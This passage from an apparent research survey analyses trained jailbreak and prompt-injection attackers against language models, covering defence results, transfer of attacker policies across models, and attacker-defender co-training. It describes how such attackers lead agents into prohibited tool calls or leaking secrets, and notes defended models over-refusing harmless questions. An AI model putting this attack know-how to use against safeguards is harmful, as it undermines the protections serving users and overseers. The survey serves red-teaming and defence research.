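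Simko and colleagues set out to test a defence of their own, which trains a model so that, if it fails, it tends to produce harmful-looking nonsense instead of real help. They chose its settings using attacks that directly alter the target's numerical inputs, then tested it against the trained attacker without further tuning. The defence lowered the ASR, averaged across judges, in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was circuit breaking on Llama-3, where it lowered the ASR from 51.8% to 46.5% against the attacks used to choose its settings, but raised it from 47.4% to 54.6% against the trained attacker. Tuning a defence against one family of attacks, even a strong one, evidently doesn't guarantee improvement against another.

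### A defence that mostly held

The best case so far for a jailbreak defence that survives a trained attacker comes from Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. Their starting point is that models usually refuse a harmful request when someone makes it plainly, and that a jailbreak works by disguising it. Activation consistency training teaches the model to process the disguised request as if it were the plain one. It minimises

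loss = Σ_ℓ Σₜ ‖ h(disguised)[ℓ, t] − h₀(plain)[ℓ, t] ‖²

Here h stands for the internal activations of the model being trained and h₀ for those of the frozen original model. The sums run over every layer ℓ and over the last few tokens *t* that the two prompts share. These tokens, usually about six, mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn, so the training acts just before the model begins to reason. A second loss of the same form, computed on harmless prompts, keeps ordinary behaviour from drifting.

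The comparison method, output consistency training, uses the same pairs of prompts but trains the model to write the reply it would have given to the plain request, including its full reasoning. Shah and colleagues applied both methods to five reasoning models, with about 100 pairs for each.

They then trained a new attacker from scratch for every combination of model and defence. Each attacker trained on 15 harmful requests, sending about 1,800 messages. In testing, it made 40 attempts at each of 85 unseen requests, in eight sessions of five rounds, for a total of 3,400 attempts per condition. In each round after the first, it read its earlier attempts, the target's replies and the judge's scores. A request counted as broken if any of its 40 attempts scored at least 0.5 on StrongREJECT.

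Unlike Nasr and colleagues, Shah and colleagues tested a trained policy on new requests, using only the text of the replies and a judge's scores. But the attacker had trained against the same target it later attacked, and it saw a score after each reply, which someone attacking a real service would have to compute themselves.

In the following table, the first figure in each cell is the ASR of a static test with one ready-made attack per request, and the second is the ASR of the trained attacker:

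| Target | No defence | Activation consistency | Output consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2%, 94% | 4.5%, 1% | 0%, 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 18.4%, 31% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2%, 100% | 2.4%, 14% | 51.0%, 31% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5%, 88% | 11.2%, 30% | 14.3%, 58% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0%, 97% | 1.0%, 0% | 0%, 6% |

(The trained attacker's figures without a defence cover all 100 requests, including the 15 it practised on.)

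Activation consistency training cut the trained attacker's success rate from over 90% to 1% or less on three models, and left it at 14% and 30% on the other two. On Gemma, the two defences performed almost the same on the static test, but the trained attacker succeeded on almost twice as many requests against output consistency training as against activation consistency training. This comparison between defences is the most reliable part of the result, because both faced attackers of the same design with the same budget.

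The near-zero figures are harder to interpret because the attacker seems not to have been very strong. On Qwen3-1.7B with output consistency training, the trained attacker succeeded on 31% of requests with 40 tries, while a single ready-made attack succeeded on 51%. The two tests used somewhat different requests, but a good adaptive attacker is unlikely to do worse than a ready-made attack.

The attacker also started at a disadvantage. Its prompt contained examples in the style of PAIR, an earlier attack in which one language model revises prompts for another, and the defence had been trained on attacks in that style. Its instructions also did not describe the defence, so it had less information than the fully informed attacker in the first premise.

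Results on the 15 practice requests give further reason for caution. On Phi-4-reasoning with output consistency training, the attacker broke 67% of the requests it had practised on but only 6% of the new ones. A defence can therefore look strong on new requests even when training on a particular request would often break it. With activation consistency training, the attackers broke none of their 15 practice requests on four of the five models. The defence may have been that strong, or the attackers may have succeeded too rarely in training to learn, as in the failed runs of Yin and colleagues and of plain GRPO in *PISmith*, and the result alone doesn't show which.

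Shah and colleagues used the same method against prompt injection, with much worse results. On Qwen3-8B with activation consistency training, static injections succeeded 0.7% of the time, but the trained attacker succeeded on 59% of new cases when given eight tries at each. On Gemma, static injections succeeded 2% of the time and the trained attacker succeeded on at least 96% of cases. At the static rates, eight tries would have succeeded on at most 6% of cases for Qwen and 15% for Gemma, so repetition alone can't explain the difference.

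The injection attacker had an easier goal, since it only had to make the target begin its reply with a given word. But it also made about 19,200 attempts in training, roughly ten times as many as the jailbreak attacker. If the jailbreak attacker had ten times the training, its results might well look more like the injection attacker's.

However, there is some evidence that a defence can hold against a kind of attack that was not used in its training. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from an undefended model that had decided to comply. The models with activation consistency training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those with output consistency training followed the substituted reasoning.

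Making the models more robust caused a moderate drop of between 3 and 8 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU would not show whether a model had started refusing harmless questions about sensitive subjects, which is the most obvious way to get a low attack success rate without getting better at recognising attacks.

### What surviving would look like

According to Nasr and colleagues, experiments can't prove that a defence is robust, only fail to show that it is broken. Such a failure is stronger evidence of robustness the harder the testers tried. A defence's survival is impressive when the model remains useful and attackers can't raise their success rate despite knowing the defence's design, having a generous budget and having shown that they can learn against strong defences.

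Zero successes on 85 requests gives a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 4%. That interval accounts for chance in which requests were tested, but not for variation between training runs. Each combination of model and defence had only one attacker, and another training run might have led to the kind of sudden discovery that broke Data Sentinel.

The next step for activation consistency training is to repeat the jailbreak test on Qwen3-8B with several independently trained attackers. The attackers should have at least the injection attacker's budget, a description of the defence and starting examples from other families of attack. Testers should monitor the reward during training. If it never changes, they should try training the attacker on easier targets or adding a bonus for varied attacks before they credit the defence. If the ASR stayed near zero in all these tests, and the model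 still answered harmless questions about sensitive subjects, that would be much stronger evidence than any defence in this section has.

Even then, the result would apply only to attackers without access to the weights. On Qwen3-8B, Shah and colleagues found a single direction in the model's activations that accounts for most of the defence's effect. When they subtracted it strongly enough, the share of jailbreaks that the defended model refused fell from about 96% to 1%.

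## Whether a trained policy works on models it never trained against

Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker for every combination of model and defence. A developer can do that with its own systems, but an outsider would have to send thousands of messages to a service whose owner can limit queries or close the account. Nellessen and Kachman (2026) point out in *David vs. Goliath* that an outsider could avoid this by training against an open model on local hardware and sending only the finished attacks to the real service. Query limits would then give much less protection. This approach depends on transfer, the success of a trained attacker on a target it did not train against.

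### Kinds of transfer

An attacker may face requests it wasn't trained on, another model from the same family, a model from a different family, or a model with an added defence. Success in one of these cases is weak evidence of success in the next, and the drops in success rate can compound when several apply at once.

Yin and colleagues trained a prompt-injection attacker only on tasks in which an agent works with GitHub, against a series of targets that ended with GPT-5.6-Terra. They then tested it on two other kinds of task and on six models it had never attacked. An untrained copy of the attacker succeeded at most 0.1% of the time against any of the six models.

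| Target | GitHub (practised) | Daily life | Shopping | All, one try | All, ten tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (trained against) | 29.2% | 17.9% | 7.9% | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 48.2% | 14.4% | 2.4% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 23.1% | 14.4% | 5.1% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 17.6% | 5.5% | 0.3% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 11.0% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
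| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 80.6% | 67.7% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 41.4% | 67.4% | 36.1% | 49.0% | 87.1% |

On the GitHub tasks, which it had practised, the attacker did better against GPT-6-Luna than against GPT-5.6-Terra, but on shopping tasks it did much worse. A tester who used only one of these sets of tasks would have concluded either that the attacker transfers perfectly to GPT-6-Luna or that it hardly transfers at all.

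The last row covers a model with an added defence, SecOPD, which trains it to resist adaptive prompt injection. The attacker still succeeded 49% of the time. Yin and colleagues give no result for the same model without SecOPD, so the defence may have blocked anywhere from none of the attacks to about half.

The attacker's success rate also depends on the benchmark. On AgentDojo, a second collection of injection tests, its single-try success rate against GPT-5.6-Terra was 10.4%, ranging from 3.4% on office tasks to 57.1% on tasks in the messaging program Slack.

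*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) sets a harder test of transfer to new requests. The attacker receives goals it never saw in training, and the test measures success differently from the training reward. An attacker that had only learned to exploit its training judge should do badly.

Attack texts can transfer to a new model, and so can the policy that writes them. In the SEMA experiments, Feng and colleagues measure how well the texts transfer. Their transfer attack success rate is the share of attacks successful on one model that also work on a second. A policy can transfer even when all its old texts fail, because it can write new ones.

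### What the TRACE attackers carried over

He and colleagues trained the same three-billion-parameter attacker separately against three models, then tested each version on all three. A fourth version trained against two of the models together. Each cell below gives the average single-try success rate, followed by the rates on HarmBench, JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak, three sets of harmful requests:

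| Trained against | Tested on Qwen2.5-7B | Tested on gpt-oss-20b | Tested on Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 43.0 (44.9, 40.0, 44.2) | 20.8 (22.6, 18.2, 21.5) | 23.2 (23.1, 21.8, 24.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9 (87.8, 95.2, 89.8) | 42.9 (43.2, 41.2, 44.2) | 41.3 (45.3, 35.2, 43.3) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.5 (85.3, 87.3, 87.0) | 80.1 (82.4, 76.7, 81.2) | 57.4 (56.0, 57.0, 59.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 (89.3, 85.5, 86.2) | 51.2 (49.9, 53.9, 49.8) | 78.4 (80.1, 75.2, 80.1) |
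| gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B | 89.6 (90.6, 87.7, 90.5) | 84.3 (83.6, 86.1, 83.2) | 87.4 (84.5, 89.1, 88.7) |

He and colleagues summarise each attacker by its average on its own target and on the others. The Qwen attacker falls from 90.94% to 42.05%, the gpt-oss attacker from 80.08% to 71.95%, and the Llama attacker from 78.43% to 69.10%. They conclude that stronger targets give more informative feedback, which leads to more general attacks.

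These averages compare attackers on different targets. Qwen2.5-7B is the easiest of the three models to attack, even for an untrained attacker. It is one of the two unfamiliar targets for both the gpt-oss and Llama attackers, while the Qwen attacker faces the two harder models. The Qwen attacker trails the others by 27 to 30 points on average, but by much less on the same target. It trails the Llama attacker by 8 points on gpt-oss-20b and the gpt-oss attacker by 16 on Llama-3.1-8B.

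So Qwen being an easy test explains much of the difference, but probably not all of it. Zymet and colleagues' selector showed a similar asymmetry. Nearly all of its gain from training on Llama-3-70B carried over to the weaker Mistral-7B, but only about half of its gain from training on Mistral-7B carried over to Llama-3-70B.

The remaining 8 and 16 points come from one training run per target, and another of TRACE's design choices, the refusal penalty, had a bigger effect than either. Removing it raised the Qwen attacker's success on gpt-oss-20b from 41.4% to 66.2%, well above the Llama attacker's 51.2%. Penalising refusals seems to teach the attacker what one model refuses, which helps against that model but hurts against others. An attacker trained on Gemma3-27B with the penalty succeeded on 83.9% of requests against Gemma and 31.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the penalty, the rates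 were 76.5% and 70.2%.

He and colleagues don't report how the gpt-oss and Llama attackers perform on unfamiliar models without the penalty. That makes it hard to tell whether training against a strong target produces more general attacks or the penalty does more damage when the target is weak.

### Training against several targets

The attacker trained against two targets has the best transfer average, 89.60%. (The paper's table swaps this figure with the attacker's average on its training targets, 85.85%.) However, the transfer average includes only one model this attacker had not trained against, Qwen2.5-7B, and the single-target attackers reached about 87% on it. He and colleagues also left the refusal penalty out of the two-target training, so the 3-point gain may not come from the second target.

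The evidence that variety helps is stronger for the models the attacker trained against. The attacker beat the gpt-oss specialist by 4 points on gpt-oss-20b and the Llama specialist by 9 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Elsewhere in the paper the specialists have slightly higher averages, which would reduce these leads to 3 and 5 points. The missing penalty can't explain the leads, because the penalty raises success on an attacker's own target. Learning to attack each model apparently helped with attacking the other, but there was only one run of each kind, so the leads could still be luck.

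*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) credits variety for the good transfer of *Jailbreak-R1*, a single-message attacker trained to generalise across several models. This is an interpretation, since the attackers compared also differed in many other ways. Variety in training has not kept *Jailbreak-R1* effective on newer models. In the SEMA-Auto experiments, it succeeded on 9.4% of HarmBench requests against DeepSeek-V4-Flash with one attempt per request.

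### Relatives and closed models

He and colleagues also tested the attackers on larger or closed models, using HarmBench requests. The first figure in each cell is the success rate on one try and the second is the rate with three tries:

| Trained against | Tested on | Tested on | Tested on | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B: 87.8, 98.1 | Qwen2.5-14B: 70.7, 88.7 | Qwen2.5-32B: 67.3, 83.2 | Qwen2.5-72B: 64.2, 78.6 |
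| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b: 84.1, 96.2 | gpt-oss-120b: 75.5, 86.2 | GPT-4.1-mini: 76.1, 89.3 | GPT-4o: 71.1, 87.4 |
| Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-27B: 76.5, 92.5 | Gemma3-4B: 80.5, 91.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 68.8, 83.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 70.2, 85.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini: 79.0, 92.5 | GPT-4o: 74.8, 88.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 79.7, 89.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 77.8, 89.3 |

The Qwen attacker did better on the larger Qwen models than on gpt-oss-20b or Llama-3.1-8B, where it reached 43% and 45% on the same requests. He et al. take this as a sign that models in a family share safety patterns. They may be right, but the larger Qwen models may just be easy for any attacker to jailbreak, as Qwen2.5-7B is. The paper doesn't test this by attacking them with a policy trained on another family.

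The Gemini results suggest that training against a variety of targets matters more than training against a model from the same family. The two-target attacker never trained against a Google model, yet it beat the Gemma attacker by 11 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both attackers trained without the refusal penalty, so this comparison has fewer confounds than most of the others.

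The paper's main text reports higher success rates on closed models, 96.7% on GPT-4o and 93.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these allow five tries per request and come from a different judge, LlamaGuard4. The earlier formula, which assumes that tries are independent and all requests are equally hard, would convert these rates to 49% and 41% on a single try. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

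The measured single-try rates in the table are much higher, at 74.8% and 77.8%. One reason may be the judge, because the table uses the HarmBench classifier, which also supplied TRACE's training reward. Another may be that requests differ in difficulty, which would make the formula underestimate the single-try rate. The three-try results fit this second explanation, because three independent tries at 74.8% each would succeed on 98.4% of requests if all were equally hard, but the measured figure for GPT-4o is 88.7%.

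### Slingshot and a reward that a program can check

Nellessen and Kachman's attacker, Slingshot, has no tools of its own. It talks to an agent that can read files, send messages or move money for its owner, and tries to get the agent to do something it would normally refuse. The attacker sees only the agent's replies and shortened tool outputs. A program checks whether the agent made the prohibited tool calls with the right arguments or revealed the targeted secret.

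Because successes were rare at first, Nellessen and Kachman added a language model's score for the attack's coherence to the training reward for success, then multiplied the sum by penalties for refusals, ended conversations and gibberish. A perfectly coherent failure could therefore earn as much as an incoherent success. Without the coherence score, success on the test tasks fell from 67.0% to 58.5%. The reported success rates use only the program's check.

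The attacker, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained on 70 tasks against the 32-billion-parameter version. In the test, it had 100 tries at each of 41 other tasks and succeeded 67.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the same model without training. The gain is large, but all the tasks are variations on a smaller number of hand-written scenarios, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks. Nellessen and Kachman also picked the test tasks because the untrained attacker almost always failed at them, which guarantees a low baseline on the training target.

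It does not guarantee one on other models, as the transfer results make clear. In this table the untrained attacker has either a plain description of its goal or a prompt with advice on how to attack:

| Target | Untrained, plain | Untrained, with advice | Slingshot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B (trained against) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
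| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 26.8% | 45.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 70B | 0.4% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The trained attacker reached 56.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but an untrained attacker with a plain prompt reached 40.7%, so training added only 15 points. It added 32 points on DeepSeek V3.1 but only 5 on Qwen2.5-72B, a close relative of the training target, so a model's similarity to the training target was a poor predictor of transfer.

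Meta-SecAlign-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to resist prompt injection. Slingshot succeeded against it more than three times as often as against the original model, and Nellessen and Kachman suggest that training against one threat can weaken a model against others. The untrained attacker's success rate also rose, from 0.4% to 20.0%, so the defended model was more compliant in general, not just more vulnerable to Slingshot. The defence relies on a separate input channel for untrusted text, which the test bypassed by sending the attacker's messages as ordinary user input. Nellessen and Kachman say many agents would receive them this way.

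Independent Slingshot training runs converged on short, formulaic messages of about 70 tokens, although the researchers had expected it to learn persuasion. During training, the version limited to one message peaked at 73.1% and the version allowed three turns peaked at 77.4%. All the transfer results come from the single-message version, which sends its whole attack before seeing a reply, so what carried over to DeepSeek and Gemini was not skill at reacting to replies.

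On the most resistant models, the pattern Slingshot had learned was counterproductive. GPT-5 Nano refused 99.0% of Slingshot's tries, compared with 61.6% of the untrained attacker's when that attacker had advice. With ten tries, Slingshot succeeded on 3.1% of tasks and the untrained attacker on 15.4%. An attacker that could notice the refusals and drop the pattern might have done better.

### Newer targets

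In the SEMA-Auto experiments, Feng and colleagues tested four multi-turn attackers that had all trained only against Llama-3.1-8B. Here are their HarmBench results, first counting only the last reply in a conversation and then counting a success at any turn:

| Attacker | Reads replies | Llama-3.1-8B (trained against) | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEMA | No | 73.0%, 92.5% | 62.9%, 78.0% | 43.4%, 67.9% |
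| TROJail | Yes | 61.6%, 64.8% | 20.8%, 22.6% | 10.7%, 13.8% |
| TRACE | Yes | 77.4%, 86.8% | 57.9%, 62.3% | 30.2%, 32.7% |
| SEMA-Auto | Yes | 77.4%, 88.1% | 80.5%, 87.4% | 66.7%, 74.8% |

When only the last reply counts, SEMA-Auto leads SEMA by 4 points on the model they trained against and by 23 points on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as we would expect if reading replies helps most when the target is unfamiliar. When any reply counts, the lead on DeepSeek shrinks to 7 points, because SEMA had often already succeeded and then lost the success by sending the rest of its seven messages. Much of SEMA-Auto's advantage thus comes from stopping at the right time, which is a reaction to the target but doesn't involve finding new weaknesses. Counting any reply somewhat favours SEMA, because it always gets seven replies, whereas SEMA-Auto usually stops after three or four.

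Reading the target's replies is also not enough for good transfer. TRACE and TROJail both do this, and both lost more of their success on DeepSeek than SEMA did. TROJail and the standard form of TRACE penalise refusals in training, and results from He and colleagues suggest that this penalty could be part of the reason.

None of these attackers succeeds often against the most robust models. SEMA-Auto's success rate on AdvBench was 76.0% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash but below 5% against GPT-5.4.

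Weak transfer can still give an attacker a useful starting point for more training. Yin and colleagues' attacker had a single-try success rate of 14.2% against Muse-Spark-1.2, which gave GRPO some successes to learn from. Further training against that model raised the rate to 61.9%. It also raised the attacker's success rate against Muse-Spark-1.3 from 6.7% to 45.4%, though the attacker had never trained against this newer version, which its developer, Meta, describes as more resistant to injection. A developer that tests a patched model only with an older attacker could easily miss this vulnerability.

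### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which targets an attacker can handle from the models' general ability, measured by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They removed the attackers' safety training to prevent refusals, then paired 22 attackers with 29 targets, for more than 600 combinations. For each pair, they ran up to four attacks on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request.

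They define the capability gap on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

For each target, the logit of the success rate is then roughly a straight line in the gap. The middle line across targets is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

For an attacker that scores 62%, about the highest in the study, this gives:

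| Target's score | Gap | Predicted ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 85% | −1.25 | 5% |

Attack success falls quickly once the target is more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their capability scores, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually heavy safety training.

All these attackers worked from prompts, without reinforcement learning. Panfilov and colleagues note that their curve may fail if training can turn a weak model into a strong attacker, and later evidence suggests it can. In He and colleagues' experiments, the best prompted multi-turn attack used GPT-4o for planning and averaged 38.4% on three open targets. The trained three-billion-parameter attackers averaged 85.0%, each attacking the target it had trained against. Reinforcement learning can make a model a far better attacker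 without adding to the knowledge that MMLU-Pro measures.

Within a model family, trained attackers tend to succeed less often against more capable targets. On Qwen models they hadn't trained against, both TRACE and Slingshot did worse as the models got larger. OpenAI reports that GPT‑Red's attacks succeed up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. The pattern doesn't hold across families. Slingshot never succeeded against Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, but succeeded 57.8% of the time against the far more capable DeepSeek V3.1. Safety training differs so much between developers that general ability is a poor predictor of which of two unrelated models will be harder to jailbreak.

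### Shared weakness or adaptive skill

A policy could succeed on an unfamiliar model because it has learned messages that exploit a weakness many models share, or because it has learned to work out a target's weaknesses from its replies. In the first case, a developer can collect the messages and train against them. In the second, the attacker would respond to that training by looking for another weakness.

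Weaknesses that models share are clearly enough to produce a good deal of transfer, even when the attacker can't adapt to the target's replies. Slingshot and the attacker from Yin and colleagues each write a single message without seeing a reply, and SEMA writes all its messages in advance. All three succeeded on models from families they had never trained against. These weaknesses can be broad. Slingshot's formula worked on some families and backfired on others, but SEMA may have learned ways of approaching a harmful request that most models handle badly.

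The evidence for adaptive skill is SEMA-Auto's lead on unfamiliar targets, which is suggestive at best. The two attackers started from different base models, and different models scored their attempts during training. Much of the lead also disappears when early successes count. Training did little to encourage this skill in most current attackers, because they trained against one model or a few in sequence.

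An experiment with an existing closed-loop attacker could separate the two explanations. Let A be the model it trained against and B an unfamiliar one. Testers would record its conversations with A and with B, keeping the failures as well as the successes. They would then send three sets of messages to fresh copies of B:

| Messages sent to B | If the attacker relies on a shared weakness | If it adapts to the target |
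| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded in conversations with A | Same success as the next row | Lowest success |
| Recorded in earlier conversations with B | Same success as the row above | Higher success |
| Written live in response to B | Perhaps higher, because the conversation makes sense | Highest success |

The comparison between the first two rows matters most because both use recorded messages, which may refer to something that this copy of B never wrote. Live messages don't have this problem, so they have an unfair advantage over either set of recordings. If the messages recorded with B still work better on B than the other recordings do, the attacker must have picked up something about B from its replies.

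All three conditions should use the same number of messages and count a success at any turn, so that stopping early makes no difference. With only one conversation for each of the 159 HarmBench requests, two conditions with true success rates of 50% could differ by 11 points through chance, so testers would want several conversations per request.

A second test would remove the shared weakness by training B to refuse the messages recorded with A. Testers would check that B still answers harmless questions, then run the frozen attacker against it again. An attacker that depends on those messages should now succeed about as often as an untrained one. An adaptive attacker should fail at first, then recover later in the conversation as it finds approaches that the extra training doesn't cover. If the attacker never recovers, the result is harder to interpret, because the extra training may also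 have made B more robust to other attacks.

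## What happens when the defender learns too

Almost all the attackers described so far trained against a fixed target. In co-training, attacker and defender train together, each against the current version of the other. When the defender gives harmful help, the attacker earns reward and the defender loses it, and both models are then updated. An attack that worked earlier in training may therefore stop earning reward, so the attacker has to find new ones.

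### Taking the reward away

Suppose a target has two weaknesses. Type A messages succeed 60% of the time and type B messages 20%. Against a fixed target, training shifts the attacker's policy towards A until it almost never sends B. A developer who collects the attacks after this mode collapse will learn only about A.

If the defender now learns to refuse A, so that A succeeds only 2% of the time, B becomes the better choice. But the attacker can learn this only if it still sends B occasionally. If it sends B once in 10,000 messages, there is a 2% chance that 1,000 messages will include a successful B. Retraining the defender removes most of the reward for repeating A, but it doesn't undo the attacker's collapse onto A.

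*Active Attacks* therefore trains the target as well as the attacker. Yun and colleagues interrupt the attacker's training at regular intervals and train the target on the successful prompts collected so far, each paired with a refusal the target wrote when instructed to refuse. They then reset the attacker to its original weights and clear its record of recent attempts. They pool the successful prompts from every round to train the final defender. The variety of these prompts stopped increasing after about five rounds.

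The attacker is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes single prompts without an assigned harmful request, so the task is closer to that of Perez and colleagues than to a jailbreak. It learns with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method that already aims for variety. Instead of looking for the single best prompt, a GFlowNet tries to produce each prompt *x* with a probability proportional to

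p₀(x) × exp( r(x) / β )

where p₀ is the probability under the starting model, *r* is the expected harmfulness score of the target's reply, and β controls how strongly the score matters. With β at 0.1, a prompt that scores 0.9 should appear about 2.7 times as often as an equally natural one that scores 0.8. In principle this keeps the weaker prompt in use. In practice, Yun and colleagues found that the GFlowNet still settled on a few easy subjects, and their sample of its prompts consists of three ways of asking for someone's home address.

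To compare methods, they trained four small open models on 1,024 prompts from each attacker, then attacked each trained model with prompts from all the methods. The defence rate is the share of prompts that drew no harmful reply:

| Source of the training prompts | Average defence rate |
| --- | --- |
| No safety training | 39.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (REINFORCE) | 81.5% |
| PPO with a bonus for novelty | 82.9% |
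| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with *Active Attacks* | 99.7% |

All the reinforcement learning methods had the same number of scored attempts, and the periodic retraining added only about 6% to the training time. The prompts also helped other models resist attacks. Qwen2.5-14B reached a defence rate of 98.0% after training on *Active Attacks* prompts found against a model about a tenth of its size, compared with 61.9% after training on GFlowNet prompts.

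The *Active Attacks* abstract reports that cross-attack success rose from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times. The two figures come from opposite match-ups: *Active Attacks* prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on *Active Attacks* prompts. The ratio is so large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero. Still, the 31.28% is good evidence that *Active Attacks* found weaknesses the GFlowNet had missed.

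The near-perfect defence rate is harder to judge because the target's safety training consisted entirely of refusals, and a model that refused every question would score 100%. Yun and colleagues found no meaningful loss on six general benchmarks, including one on school mathematics, so the model had not started refusing everything. It may still refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

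### Training both models with GRPO

*Active Attacks* retrains the defender only a few times. Other methods alternate between training the attacker and training the defender every few steps, which makes it hard to keep the two evenly matched, because refusing a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. If both models start untrained, the defender soon blocks almost every attack and neither learns much. An earlier co-training method, AdvGame, used preference comparisons instead of GRPO because GRPO proved unstable in this setting.

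Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft made GRPO work with a method they call AdvGRPO. The attacker trains alone first, so it is already capable when co-training starts. The two models then take turns, with one frozen for ten steps while the other learns. On harmful requests, the defender's reward is one minus the attacker's score. On harmless requests, it earns reward for being helpful, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

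AdvGRPO also changes how the attacker combines its rewards. The attacker gets one score for the target's reply and another for its own message, which should stay on the subject and follow the assigned strategy. Adding the scores before computing advantages lets whichever score varies more drown out the other. AdvGRPO computes a separate advantage for each score and then adds the advantages. Here is an example with four attempts and equal weights:

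| Attempt | Score for the reply | Score for the message | Advantage from the added scores | Added separate advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.58 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.73 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Only attempt 1 made any progress with the target, but adding the scores before computing advantages would teach the attacker to avoid attempts like it. Computing a separate advantage for each score lets the attacker learn from that attempt. AdvGRPO then rescales the results across the whole batch. The defender has only one kind of reward for each request, so using separate advantages mainly affects the attacker.

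Bullwinkel and colleagues removed each of the three ingredients in turn and trained with three random seeds. Every version trained stably, so no single ingredient is necessary for stability. They did not remove all three at once, so the instability in AdvGame remains unexplained. The ingredients seem to matter more for the defender's safety. The success rate of jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection rose from 21.8% to 32.1% without the attacker's initial training, and to 30.4% without separate advantages. But the standard deviation between seeds was about 15 points in both cases, so three runs are too few to be confident about either effect.

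The next table compares the defenders, all based on Qwen2.5-7B. Self-RedTeam is an earlier method in which one model plays both attacker and defender, and DAN is a collection of role-play jailbreaks.

| Defender | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | Answers to harmless XSTest questions | Answers to harmless WildJailbreak questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No co-training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
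| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

AdvGame produced the safest defender on these tests, but it refused nearly one in five of the XSTest questions, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. AdvGRPO's defender avoided this but was somewhat less safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a stronger attacker produces a more robust defender, because training against the larger attacker led to lower attack success rates on every safety test. It also led to more refusals of harmless questions, so part of the gain may come from a more cautious model. All the safety tests use fixed prompts, so they don't measure how the defenders would fare against a new attacker trained to break them.

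Even with co-training, the attacker's strategies collapsed to a narrow set of framings (mode collapse). Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this may be why the defender did poorly on DAN. They tried two ways to keep the attacker's wording varied. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged, since a policy can vary its wording widely while repeating one idea. They propose rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones. Unlike *Active Attacks*, AdvGRPO never resets its attacker. This might also contribute to the collapse, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to tell.

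*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly trains two separate models with alternating GRPO updates and gives the attacker a head start. The attacker first learns from examples of 20 rewriting styles, with reasoning supplied by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *MAGIC* keeps the models separate because a single model that plays both roles, as in Self-RedTeam, has to adjust the same weights towards opposite goals.

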